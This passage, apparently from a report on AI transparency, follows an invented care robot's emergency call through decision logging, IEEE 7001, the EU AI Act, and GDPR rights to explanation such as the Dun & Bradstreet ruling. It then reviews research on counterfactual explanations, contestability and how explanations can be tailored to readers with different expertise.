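The result leads her to R2 and the smoke alarm. To test this explanation, she replays the incident in a simulator with the recorded inputs, the software the robot was running and the rules in force that morning. She first runs it unchanged. If the simulated robot doesn't call at 10:02:00, the record is probably missing something that influenced the real one. She then changes one thing at a time.

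| Change | What the simulated robot does |
|---|---|
| None | Calls at 10:02:00 |
| No smoke alarm | Doesn't call; asks her again at 10:03:00 |
| She agrees to a call after the fall | Calls at 10:00:10 |
| First version of R3 | Reports that R2 requires a call and R3 forbids it |

The second replay shows that the robot would not have called at 10:02:00 without the alarm. The third shows that the robot took her refusal into account, because it would otherwise have called almost two minutes earlier.

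The investigator can work out afterwards what the rules allowed the robot to do. To judge whether it could have acted otherwise, she also needs to know which options it evaluated, and she can learn that only if the planning component logged them at the time.

| Option at 10:01:30 | Under the rules | What the planner logged |
|---|---|---|
| Call at once | Allowed | Rejected, to give the operator thirty seconds |
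| Tell her about the smoke, ask again, then call | Allowed until 10:03:30 | Nothing |
| Ring her carer instead | Breaks R2 | Blocked by the governor |

The empty entry is the most useful one for preventing a repeat. The robot had time to tell the user about the smoke while it waited for the operator, but its planner never evaluated that option. The rule authors could add a rule that requires it. If the planner were a language model, its list of options could be as incomplete as its written reasoning, and the investigator would have to rely more on replays.

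### What IEEE 7001 and the AI Act ask for

IEEE 7001-2021 defines transparency in terms an assessor can test. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) explain the draft standard, which they helped write, in *IEEE P7001*. The draft rates transparency from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For each level, the assessor checks only whether the robot or its documentation has a stated property. The published standard also has five levels for each group, according to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*.

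The draft's levels for investigators build on one another:

| Level | What the draft requires | What this would add for ALMI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A device that records the robot's surroundings for playback | Images and sound from the room |
| 2 | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs | The fall, the refusal, the alarm and the call |
| 3 | A log that follows an existing standard and includes high-level decisions | The decision to call |
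| 4 | The reasons for those decisions | The alarm and R2 |
| 5 | Tools for visualising the log | A timeline of the incident |

A manufacturer could follow the black-box draft completely and remain at level 2, because the draft makes the decision field optional. Even in their summary of the higher levels, Winfield and colleagues don't mention rule versions or rejected options. For ALMI, level 4 seems the minimum, because an investigator who knows only that the robot decided to call can't tell whether it responded to the fall or to the smoke.

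Certifiers start with documents that show how the manufacturer tested the system. At higher levels they may receive a simulation of the system, or the source code and everything else they need to repeat the tests. For lawyers and expert witnesses, the levels mostly concern the manufacturer. For example, the maker of a vacuum cleaner for hospitals has certified quality management (level 1), an ethical risk assessment (level 2), procedures for ethical governance (level 3) and complete audit trails of all these (level 4). The vacuum cleaner's log contains no personal data, but ALMI's log can't avoid it, because the user's refusal is itself personal data.

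A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a robot with a user manual and no log could comply. Winfield and colleagues warn that a claim of compliance alone would be misleading. A lawyer should ask what level the system reaches for each group.

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires that high-risk systems can log events automatically throughout their lifetime. This duty will apply from the same dates as the duties on human oversight. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, and it doesn't explicitly require logs to include reasons.

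Article 13 requires instructions for deployers, such as ALMI's care provider, that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, limitations, foreseeable risks and oversight measures and, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs. Under Articles 19 and 26, providers and deployers must normally keep the logs they control for at least six months. If ALMI counts as high-risk, a black box that overwrites its log after a week would not be enough. Saving an image every ten seconds for six months would produce about 1.6 million images, which is another reason to store images separately and delete most of them early.

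Auditors need access to more than logs. *Legal Provocations for HCI* (Urquhart, McGarry and Crabtree, 2022) analyses the Act as the European Commission proposed it in 2021. Under that proposal, an independent body had to assess some high-risk systems. It could get full access to the training and test data and, on a reasoned request, to the source code. It also had to approve any later change that could affect the system's compliance. To know whether R3's third version needed such approval, an auditor has to compare it with the version she assessed, so she too needs the rule's history.

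### Justifying an action after the fact

Replaying an incident is much less informative if a neural network made the decision, because the investigator can see that changing an input changed the action, but not how. *Reasonable Machines* (Benzmüller and Lomfeld, 2020) proposes holding such a system to account without looking inside it, by adding a separate layer that works with explicit legal and moral rules, written for instance in LogiKEy's logics. When the network proposes an action, the layer searches the rules for an argument that the action is permitted or required. If it finds one, that argument becomes the basis of an explanation. The layer is also meant to control what the system does.

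If a neural network had selected the call at 10:02:00, the layer could derive a justification without using any information about what had happened inside the network. It would need only the fact that the smoke alarm had sounded and R2, which requires a call within two minutes of an alarm.

Benzmüller and Lomfeld support the proposal by comparing it with how people give reasons. In most current models in moral psychology, they write, emotional intuition is an initial driving force of human action and reasons come later, but society holds people to account through those reasons. If someone's action and her reasons both comply with shared moral or legal standards, others can ignore what originally moved her. Benzmüller and Lomfeld compare the hidden processing in a neural network to such an intuition and conclude that the network doesn't have to be transparent, as long as the system can give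 acceptable reasons afterwards. They think a society with many different values needs these reasons to keep its moral and legal order coherent.

They would even accept reasons generated by a second neural network, provided the reasons consistently meet the standards. This is harder to defend than a logical derivation from R2, because a lawyer can check each step of the derivation, but nobody can see where the second network went wrong if it gives a bad reason.

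The main objection to the proposal is that a valid justification can hide the real cause of a decision. If a fault had discarded the user's refusal and the robot had called under the fall rule, the layer would still find R2 and justify the call. Benzmüller and Lomfeld allow this, saying the layer may justify a decision with an "alternative argument" instead of reconstructing it. Asghari, Birner and colleagues raise a similar concern in *What to explain when explaining is difficult?* (2021) about explanations from a second, approximate model. They ask whether the goal is to justify the decision or to understand how the original model reached it. They also cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that methods applied to a model from outside are not faithful to what it computes.

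Benzmüller and Lomfeld answer that accountability concerns compliance. A court deciding whether ALMI was allowed to call needs to know whether the call complied with the rules. R2 depends only on the alarm and the time, so the call complied with R2 no matter which component produced it.

This answer works for R2, but it fails when the law forbids certain reasons. Asghari and colleagues describe how the company Svea Ekonomi refused a loan to a Finnish man who had no negative credit record. The company had relied on statistics about groups, and his own income and credit rating had played no part. He would have received the loan if he had been a woman, lived in a city or spoken Swedish as his mother tongue. In 2018, a Finnish tribunal prohibited the practice as discrimination. A layer that searched for a lawful reason to refuse him might well have found one, such as the size of the loan, but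 the tribunal had to know what had actually caused the refusal to judge whether it was lawful.

A justification is more convincing if the layer runs before the action and can block it, as a governor does. A lawyer should also ask the layer to justify the opposite action. Under ALMI's original rules, the layer could have cited R2 to justify the call and R3 to justify not calling, so she would have learned little from either justification.

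Benzmüller and Lomfeld call their paper a research manifesto and report no working system or experiments. For now, ALMI's team would do best to offer each kind of account for the question it can answer:

| Account | Question | Answer for the call at 10:02:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision record | What happened, and what did the robot know? | It knew of the refusal and the alarm, and called 30 seconds after the alarm |
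| Causal explanation | What produced the call? | The alarm triggered R2 |
| Justification | Did the rules permit or require it? | R2 required a call by 10:03:30, and R3's ban had ended |
| Rule history | Who decided that the robot should act this way? | R2's authors and the care provider that released it |

### Where developers and lawyers part

Asghari and colleagues wrote their report after a five-day workshop where people from law, design and computer science tried to interpret a phrase in the EU's data protection law, which gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions. Lawyers can read "logic" as the structure and sequence of the data processing. In computer science, the word suggests the explicit rules used in the type of AI that is already easiest to explain, and it describes neural networks poorly.

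Developers also want explanations that help them understand and debug a model, while lawyers ask whether an explanation would enable the affected person to challenge the decision. Suppose ALMI discards any answer with a confidence below 0.60. A developer needs only to see that the user's "no" scored 0.91. A lawyer whose client mumbles may ask who chose 0.60, and how often the robot discards genuine refusals from people with slurred speech.

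The answers to those questions are in the design documents, not in the log. Asghari and colleagues recommend that developers document their data, choice of model and tests for every system that makes decisions with personal data. This documentation would help lawyers and auditors with general questions, but it wouldn't show what the robot heard on a particular morning, so ALMI needs the log as well.

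The needs of lawyers and investigators can also conflict. Winfield and colleagues explain in *Robot Accident Investigation* that information collected in a major aviation accident investigation may be used only to improve safety, not to punish individuals or pursue legal claims. Staff speak more openly as a result. If the same rule applied to ALMI, the user's lawyer could lose access to the best evidence for the user's claim. A reasonable compromise would be to give both sides the decision record and keep the investigator's interviews confidential.

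Trade secrets may keep some information from lawyers, ethicists, auditors and investigators alike. Asghari and colleagues report that German courts let the credit agency SCHUFA withhold information as a business secret. In 2014, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency generally need not disclose its complete scoring formula. Some legal commentators would require disclosure if a person could not otherwise find and correct an error. In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice limited the defence by ruling that a company claiming a trade secret must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

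ALMI's rules are unlikely to be secret, but its speech recogniser may belong to a supplier who refuses to reveal how it works. The investigator can often do without that knowledge. If the supplier runs the recording of the user's answer through the same version of the recogniser while she watches, she can see what output the robot received from it.

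## Explanations owed to people affected by a decision

ALMI's user can't read a decision record while lying on the floor of a smoky home. The "Why did you do that?" button that Charisi and colleagues propose for care robots would give her a spoken answer. She may not be able to reach a button after a fall, so the robot should also respond if she asks aloud.

### What stands behind the "why" button

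If she asks just after 10:02:00, she is probably frightened, so the robot should first tell her that help is coming: "The smoke alarm went off, so I called for help. They should be here in about eight minutes." It can then explain why it called despite her refusal: "You told me not to call when you fell. I called because of the alarm." Without those last two sentences, she might think the robot hadn't listened to her.

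A user with a cognitive impairment may forget the answer and ask again. The robot should then repeat the same words, because different wording could make her think there is a new emergency. She may also want to ask the next day, when she is calm and her carer is with her, so the robot has to store the answer.

The facts in the answer should come from the decision record, and the rule authors should approve the wording in advance. A language model that wrote the answer on the spot might give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the call. If the record contains no reason, the robot should say it doesn't know and pass the question to a named person at the care provider. That person also has to handle complaints, which the robot can't do.

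The answer should include what the robot believed about her. After her second fall there was no smoke, and the robot called because a fault made it interpret her "no" as agreement. "I called because you had fallen" would be true, but it would hide the mistake. Adding "and I understood that you agreed" would let her correct the robot by replying that she hadn't.

When a computer rejects someone's application for a loan or a phone contract, the company may have relied on wrong information that the applicant has never seen. In the EU, the applicant has a legal right to an explanation.

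### The ten-euro phone contract

The leading case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, using an automated credit assessment, had rated her as not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the logic of the assessment. The company refused, citing a trade secret. It had told her only that the calculation gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her included a score showing very good credit standing, which made the decision against her harder to understand.

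In 2019 an Austrian court ruled in CK's favour, but the company still gave her nothing more. A court in Vienna then had to decide exactly what information the company owed her. The court's expert listed her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. To let her check this, the expert also wanted the company to provide a list of the scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

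The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires this much. The Court held that CK has a genuine right to an explanation of how the automated process works and of the result it produced for her. The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied". CK must be able to understand which of her data the process used. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court's press release on the judgment, adds that she must also be able to understand how the process used them. The controller must explain the process even if it is complicated.

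The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company used a different calculation from the one it described to her, it must explain the one it used.

The judgment also limited the trade-secret defence. When disputed information is said to contain trade secrets or other people's data, the authority or court that receives it decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. The Court ruled this out because a country can't decide in advance how the competing interests should be balanced.

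The commentary *Dun & Bradstreet* calls the judgment a pyrrhic victory for people who want to contest a decision. It objects that the Court excludes in-depth technical information and adds a burdensome balancing procedure. The case supports the complaint about burden, since CK won in 2019 and the Court's answer came more than five years later. The complaint about technical information is less convincing for most people, who could do little with the formula. But an expert acting for CK could have used the formula to check the score, and the Court's standard of intelligibility should not prevent a company from giving such an expert more technical information.

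### Who owes what, and from when

The judgment interprets Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, whose phrase about "logic" lawyers and computer scientists read differently. Scholars had argued for years over whether the article created a right to an explanation. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Goodman and Flaxman said in 2017 that it did, and Wachter and colleagues disagreed.

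Two later laws contain similar rights. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, compares all three:

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes it | The controller | The deployer | The lender |
| For which decisions | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems in Annex III, with such effects, if the person considers that they harm her health, safety or fundamental rights | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data |
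| What the person receives | The logic, significance and expected consequences | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | The logic and risks of the processing, and its significance and effect on the decision |

The GDPR has applied since May 2018. The blog article *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026) gives 20 November 2026 as the start date for the credit directive's provisions. The date for Article 86 is less clear. It is in the Act's section on remedies, separate from the high-risk duties that the Digital Omnibus postponed, so a deployer shouldn't assume that compliance can wait.

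An applicant may also have to ask a different company under each law. CK claimed against the company that calculated her score, although it was the operator that refused her the contract. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court decided that a score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. Under Article 86, CK would ask the company that used the system.

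Górski argues that Article 86 doesn't apply to credit scoring because the credit directive already provides a right to an explanation. However, Article 86 gives way to other EU laws only "to the extent" that they provide this right, so it might still apply where the directive's right is narrower.

ALMI's user would have a weaker claim. Annex III doesn't list care robots as such, and a court might not treat an emergency call as a decision about her under the GDPR. But Article 15 also gives her a right to a copy of her personal data, even if no automated decision is involved. She could use it to find out whether the robot had recorded her refusal.

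### Two ways to change one credit decision

The Court suggested telling people how different data would have changed the result, which closely resembles giving them a counterfactual explanation. Programs usually generate these explanations by searching for the smallest change to the person's data that would have reversed the decision.

Suppose a bank uses this invented rule:

```
accept if  income in thousands / 2  −  2 × missed payments  ≥  12
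```

| | Income | Missed payments | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 30 | 2 | 15 − 4 = 11 | Refuse |
| One missed payment fewer | 30 | 1 | 15 − 2 = 13 | Accept |
| A higher income | 32 | 2 | 16 − 4 = 12 | Accept |

Changing the number of missed payments by one or income by two thousand would reverse the decision, and which change is smaller depends on how the program measures them. If it compares the raw numbers, the change in missed payments is smaller. If it compares each change with how much applicants usually differ, the change in income may be smaller, because incomes vary widely and most people miss few payments.

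The bank should choose the explanation that suits what the applicant wants to do. If she accepts the decision and wants to succeed next time, telling her about income is more useful, because she can't undo a payment she missed last year. Researchers call this recourse. The advice may still fail if it comes from a program that changes one number at a time and keeps the others the same, because a better-paid job in another city might bring higher rent and a third missed payment. Her score would then be 16 − 6 = 10, lower than before.

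If she thinks the decision is wrong, the missed payment may be more useful. She might remember missing only one, and the explanation shows that a single wrong entry would have led the bank to refuse the loan. The income could also reveal a mistake, for example if she earns 33 but the bank recorded 30. Since the bank doesn't know which entry is wrong, it should show her both changes and the data it used.

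Neither change tells her whether the rule is fair. She can work out that one missed payment counts as much as €4,000 of income, but not whether it should. Nor can she tell whether the bank left something out. Suppose it actually used this rule:

```
accept if  income in thousands / 2  −  2 × missed payments
           −  1 if the applicant lives in the east of the city  ≥  11
```

If she lives in the east, her score is 15 − 4 − 1 = 10, and the bank refuses her. With one fewer missed payment she would score 12, and with an income of 32 she would score 11, so both counterfactuals are still true. But with the same income and payment record, she would have scored 11 and received the loan if she lived in the west. If most people in the east belong to one ethnic group, the rule may be discriminatory, and the bank could still send her the same explanation as before.

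Making an explanation faithful to the model doesn't solve this problem. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026), which ranks explanation methods by how well they could satisfy the Act, points out that an explanation is still faithful if it correctly shows a model's bias. In the example, both counterfactuals are accurate, and neither even shows the bias.

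### Can an explanation prove that a decision was wrong?

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that common explanation methods can't show that a particular decision was wrong. They judge whether a decision is wrong by the decision-maker's own standards. For example, a bank's decision is wrong if it refuses a loan to an applicant whose true data give her a high enough chance of repaying it.

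Suppose the applicant argues that people with incomes of 30 and 32 are so alike that they should get the same decision. If she is right, the bank has made a mistake about one of them. But the mistake may be that it would accept the person with 32, so she hasn't shown that it should have accepted her. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a counterfactual combined with a correct intuition of this kind shows only that the bank made an error somewhere near her case.

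They reach similar results for two other methods. LIME, the method behind the aircraft operator's heatmap, might suggest that asking for a larger loan would have raised her chances. That would be odd, and it may show that the model's estimates are off for some similar applications, but her refusal could still be right. Anchors are conditions under which a system's decision almost always stays the same in similar cases. They can conflict with what people consider a good reason, but this too reveals only an error in some similar case.

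Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision:

- **Wrong data.** If one of the missed payments belongs to somebody with the same name, the applicant's true score is 13. The bank can't easily refuse to change its decision without questioning its own rule.
- **Evidence the system ignored.** She might show that both payments failed because of a fault at her previous bank. The system has no field for this, so a person has to weigh it.
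- **Disagreement between equally good models.** A bank that learns its rule from data could have trained many models that perform equally well. If 60 of 100 such models refuse her and 40 accept her, at least 40 must be wrong about her, whichever answer is right.

The third kind is weaker than the other two. The smaller group can never be more than half of the models, so this minimum can't show that a refusal is more likely wrong than right. It does show that the outcome depended heavily on arbitrary choices in training, which is a good reason for a person to review the case.

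No published reply addresses these proofs directly, but Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, are somewhat more hopeful about counterfactuals. They ask only for enough evidence to start a review, whereas Freiesleben and colleagues ask what would justify reversing the decision. An applicant who learns that she would have received the loan if she had lived at another address has good grounds to demand a review. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave discrimination aside, so the two papers disagree less than they might seem to.

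Huang and Grote also see serious problems with counterfactuals. A bank whose interests conflict with the applicant's can choose a harmless counterfactual and leave out an embarrassing one. Checking every possibility takes a lot of work, because a system might accept a woman of colour only if both her race and her sex were different. Ten protected characteristics give 1,023 combinations to test, even if each has only one alternative value. Counterfactuals are also an inefficient way to find wrong data, since it is easier to show the applicant her record and ask whether it is correct.

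Huang and Grote propose letting a person affected by a decision put a limited number of her own questions to the system, such as "What if I lived in the west?" The number is limited because somebody with unlimited questions could copy the model or infer other people's data. A case worker who knows the law and the system would help her choose what to ask. Huang and Grote admit that this costs money and that people could use what they learn to game the system. They leave open how much cost is acceptable.

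### Explaining or justifying a refusal

Górski argues that technical explanations don't serve the law's purpose. He calls them a "regulatory fiction", because a company can comply formally by giving a customer weights and percentages that she can't use. He compares a bank that relies on a credit agency to a judge, who must give reasons and can't simply say that an expert witness decided the case. In his view, a bank refusing credit should set out the facts, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument that leads from them to the refusal.

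This would give the applicant something she could dispute. But, as with Benzmüller and Lomfeld's justifications, the bank could cite the two missed payments without mentioning the east of the city. The Court of Justice of the European Union requires an explanation of the principles *actually* applied, so such a justification probably wouldn't satisfy the GDPR. The bank should give both the real basis for the decision and its reasons for considering that basis acceptable.

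General information about the system isn't enough either. Górski reports that in 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court required a company to disclose only the overall weights of the factors. But a system may give income half the weight on average and still refuse a particular person because of her credit history. The 2025 judgment gives people a right to an explanation of their own result, so overall weights alone would probably no longer be enough.

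*An Uninterpretable Right* makes the more basic objection that the law expects reasons and causes people can understand, which most machine-learning systems can't meaningfully provide. This is a good argument against using such systems for some decisions, but simpler models would solve only part of the problem. The invented credit rule fits on one line, and an applicant could still receive a useless explanation of it.

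### What a notice needs

*Beyond Explanation* (2026) describes an applicant who learns that she was refused because of a short credit history and too much debt. She understands the decision but can't challenge it. To do so, she would have to check her data, test whether changes would alter the result, and compare her treatment with that of similar applicants.

A notice about the invented loan could give her most of this:

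| What the notice tells her | What she can do with it |
|---|---|
| The bank's system refused the loan automatically, using payment data from a credit agency | Write to the company that can correct the mistake |
| Income: €30,000, from your application. Missed payments: March and June, from the agency | Check each entry and correct it |
| You scored 11 and needed 12. Each €2,000 of income adds a point, and each missed payment takes off two | Recalculate the score |
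| You would have received the loan with one missed payment fewer or an income of €32,000 | See which errors matter, or plan her next application |
| The system did not consider your savings or why you missed the payments | Send evidence that it ignored |
| You can ask three questions about other values, with help from an adviser | Test whether her address made a difference |
| A named employee who can reverse the decision will review it if you write within 30 days | Give her view and contest the refusal |

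The last row reflects Article 22 of the GDPR, which for many automated decisions gives people the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The employee who reviews the refusal needs the authority to reverse it, or the review will be a formality. The notice can include the formula because it is short and easy to follow. For a complicated model, the bank would have to describe the main factors in words.

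The notice can't include a comparison with similar applicants, since that would reveal their data. In a case like CK's, the authority or a court could instead look at those applicants' scores and tell her whether the company had treated her consistently.

ALMI's provider could give the user a similar notice the day after the incident. Nobody can take back an emergency call, so contesting it means correcting what the robot recorded, choosing another preset or asking the provider to review the smoke rule. The notice should include "You refused help at 10:00:00" in its first lines, because the user, or a carer who was there, may know that this is wrong.

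## Adapting an explanation to the reader's expertise

A geriatric nurse who goes through ALMI's notice with the user knows much more about falls than the developer of the fall detector. But if the notice listed the speech recogniser's score for having heard the word "no" as "confidence 0.91", the nurse might wrongly conclude that the user had been quite sure she didn't want help.

### Experts who are also novices

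Three kinds of expertise affect how people read an explanation of ALMI's call. AI expertise covers how the robot's components work, domain expertise covers falls, dementia and care at home, and legal or ethical expertise covers the norms behind the rules. Few readers have all three. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) points out that a domain expert can handle complex explanations and subtle data without being familiar with machine learning.

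Experts can misread an entry because it resembles something in their own field:

| Entry in the decision record | What it records | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|
| confidence 0.91 | The recogniser's score for having heard "no" | Nurse: the user was sure of her answer |
| userResponsive = true | She answered the robot | Nurse: she was alert and knew where she was |
| humanAssents = false | She didn't agree to a call | Lawyer: she had the capacity to refuse, and did |
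| R3's ban ended at 10:01:00 | The fall rule no longer forbade a call | Developer: her refusal no longer mattered |

People with an AI background also misread explanations. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) describes a study in which people with and without that background put unwarranted faith in numerical explanations. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) reports signs from a case study that people's backgrounds affected how understandable they found explanations and how much confidence they had in them. The differences were greatest between people with and without technical knowledge of computing.

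The reader's knowledge of the domain also matters. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) summarises an experiment with two tasks: predicting forest cover, which participants knew little about, and predicting whether offenders would reoffend, which they knew more about. How well each explanation method worked depended heavily on this knowledge. ALMI's developer may understand every number in the record but not know that a frightened person with dementia may say "no" to any question.

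### From the reader's questions to a view

Designers can avoid guessing what readers need by collecting their questions first. *Questioning the AI* (2020) presents a bank of questions that users might ask about an AI system. The questions cover the system's inputs, outputs and performance, how it works, why it did one thing and not another, and what would happen if something changed. The researchers developed the bank in interviews with 20 IBM designers about what they knew of users' needs. *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) found only a few papers that had used the bank to study users' needs empirically.

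*Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021) turns the question bank into a procedure. Its researchers interviewed nine doctors and research nurses about a system that predicts adverse events in healthcare. They recommend first agreeing on the problem and the AI's task, then asking what questions the AI must answer to be useful, why the person would ask each one, and what a good answer would look like. The reason for a question matters for ALMI because a nurse and a lawyer may both ask "Did she refuse?", the nurse to find out whether the user was confused and the lawyer to find out whether the robot had to obey her.

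Another way to collect questions is a Wizard of Oz study, in which users talk to a system they believe is autonomous while a hidden person gives the answers. *XAI Interface*, a design pattern from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, recommends this for conversational interfaces. ALMI's team could stage the incident this way and write down what people ask.

Once the team has the questions, it can arrange the answers in layers, so that more detail opens only when a reader asks for it:

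1. The robot called the emergency services because the smoke alarm sounded. The user had refused help before the alarm.
2. The smoke rule requires a call within two minutes, even if she objects. The robot can't tell a fire from a burnt pan.
3. The times, measures and rule versions.
4. The sound and images, for readers with the right to see them.

Many readers will stop after the first layer, so anything that could change their decision belongs there. If the refusal appeared only in the third layer, a hurried manager could close a complaint without learning about it. The second layer includes a weakness of the rule because the professionals Hoffman and colleagues interviewed needed to know how a system fails and misleads as much as how it works.

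Each term in the rules needs a fixed translation. The people who write the rules could agree that "humanAssents = false" always becomes "She didn't agree to a call" and never "She withheld consent", which a lawyer might read as a finding about her capacity. Each number should appear with what it measures and the threshold it had to reach.

The evidence doesn't support a simple rule such as giving novices pictures and experts text. In *eXplainMR* (2025), a study of people learning to use ultrasound, novices found labelled images more helpful than text with the same information, and more experienced trainees found detailed text overwhelming. But trainees valued text about the anatomy of the heart because it helped them imagine what they couldn't see. *Evaluating graph-based explanations for AI-based recommender systems* (2024) found that experts understood text better than a graph, with no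 such difference for non-experts. The paper contrasts this result with earlier research in which lay users did better with text than with visual explanations.

The preferred format can also depend on whether the explanation is accurate. In *Explainability for Transparent Conversational Information-Seeking* (2024), users rated a search assistant's answers as equally useful on average whether the explanations were textual or visual. They preferred visuals when the explanations were accurate and text when they contained errors. They rated answers with no explanation the most useful.

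A timeline would suit the order of events in ALMI's incident, because a reader can see at once that the refusal came before the alarm. A sentence is better for explaining the reason for the call, because a timeline that shows an alarm followed by a call doesn't show that the alarm caused the call.

### One emergency call in four views

The views below all come from the decision record for the call at 10:02:00.

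| Reader | View | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | CallEmergencySupport at 10:02:00, line open 10:02:02. Trigger: SmokeDetectorAlarm 10:01:30, R2 version 1, deadline 10:03:30. humanAssents = false (transcript "no", confidence 0.91, minimum 0.60). R3 ban ended 10:01:00. Operator input: none | Why R2 has no exceptions, and who approved it |
| Lawyer | The robot called at 10:02:00 because of a smoke alarm at 10:01:30. Rule R2, version 1, required a call by 10:03:30 whether or not the user agreed. She had refused help at 10:00:00, after her fall. Rule R3, version 3, forbade a call only until 10:01:00 | How the robot recognised her answer; whether she had the capacity to refuse |
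| Ethicist | The user refused help after a fall. When the smoke alarm sounded, the robot called without telling her about the smoke or asking again, although it had time to do both. The smoke rule makes no exception for a refusal | Rule versions, exact times and component data |
| Operator | **Emergency services called: smoke alarm.** User on floor since 10:00, refused help before the alarm, not asked since. Cause of smoke unknown. Buttons: speak to user, cancel call | How the rules work, which she learned in training |

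Each omission is reasonable for the reader's usual task, but she should be able to open the omitted part if she is authorized to read it. The ethicist, for example, may want to know whether the robot nearly misheard the user.

These views agree, but views of the same record can also contradict each other. In the record of the user's second fall, for example, the transcript contained "no" but humanAssents was true. If the developer's view used the transcript and the lawyer's view used humanAssents, the developer would read that the user had said no, and the lawyer would read that the user had agreed to the call. Both views would copy their part of the record correctly, but the lawyer might advise her client to drop a justified complaint.

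To prevent this, the team can link all entries about the same fact and have a program compare them before it produces any view. If the entries conflict, every view should show the conflict: "The robot heard 'no' but recorded agreement." Views should also never present the robot's interpretation as a fact about the person.

Wording can create another contradiction even if the record is consistent. An ethicist might read that the robot "overrode the user's refusal", while a lawyer reads that she "never refused this call". The rule authors may disagree about whether her answer also covered a fire, so the wording of each view should leave that question open.

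### What happens when readers can ask

TalkToModel was an early system for answering readers' questions that a prepared view does not cover. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, describe how it interprets a question in ordinary language, runs a suitable explanation method and replies in words. In their evaluation, 73% of healthcare workers agreed that they would use it over existing systems to understand a model that predicts disease, and 85% of machine-learning professionals agreed that it was easier to use. These figures measure people's opinions of the system, which may differ from how well they understood the model.

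*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* compared several explanation interfaces and found overreliance on the AI system among their users. The 306 participants judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from a system that was right in 70% of cases. One group saw only the advice. The others could also explore five explanation methods through a dashboard, a conversation with set menus, a version of that conversation that referred to the user's own criteria, or a free conversation with GPT-4.

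| Interface | Average time in minutes | Correct decisions | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 22 | 62% | 0.57 |
| Dashboard | 34 | 65% | 0.29 |
| Conversation with menus | 52 | 67% | 0.23 |
| Menus plus the user's own criteria | 45 | 64% | 0.26 |
| Free conversation with GPT-4 | 62 | 63% | 0.11 |

People who talked to GPT-4 spent almost three times as long as those who saw only the advice. They were also less self-reliant, meaning they gave up their own correct answers far more often when the advice was wrong. The differences in correct decisions were not statistically significant.

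The paper's abstract reports that conversation improved understanding compared with the dashboard, but the planned test found no significant difference. The GPT-4 group did worse on the objective measure, which compared the three factors people said they had relied on with the factors that mattered most to the system. That measure has a weakness, because someone may understand the system perfectly and still choose to decide on other grounds. The researchers also added the GPT-4 group after registering their plan. Newer models might explain more accurately, but they might also be more convincing when they are wrong.

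A safer form of conversation for ALMI would offer a short menu of questions, with answers drawn from the record, and refer any other question to a person. The menu wouldn't prevent overreliance, as the table shows, but the team could check every answer in advance.

### Language models that rewrite explanations

A language model can also rewrite a technical explanation in ordinary words. To test this, Truss and colleagues showed 128 people seven charts and heatmaps, such as a plot of Shapley values, once alone and once with a text by GPT-5.6 Sol. The text raised their agreement with "I understand how the model works" by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and their trust in the model's prediction by 0.26 points. People with the least experience of such explanations gained the most.

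The experiment didn't test whether participants understood the charts correctly. The researchers also instructed GPT-5.6 Sol to include relevant accuracy improvements, which might explain the gain in trust. The text for a heatmap of a circuit board stated that heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%, and someone who couldn't read the heatmap might trust the prediction more after reading that. Only 75 of the 128 participants passed all the attention and honesty checks, although the results were similar among those who did.

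There is some evidence that narrative explanations can improve people's understanding of a model. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a study of XAIStories, in which a language model turned technical explanations into short narratives. General users found the narratives more convincing than the technical explanations in about nine out of ten cases. Their objective understanding of the model's reasoning also tended to improve greatly when the narratives were based on Shapley values.

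Written explanations seem to help laypeople most. In *ContextualSHAP* (2025), laypeople rated explanations as easier to understand when text accompanied a chart, and easier still when the text fitted their context. The added context made little difference to experts, who wanted short text.

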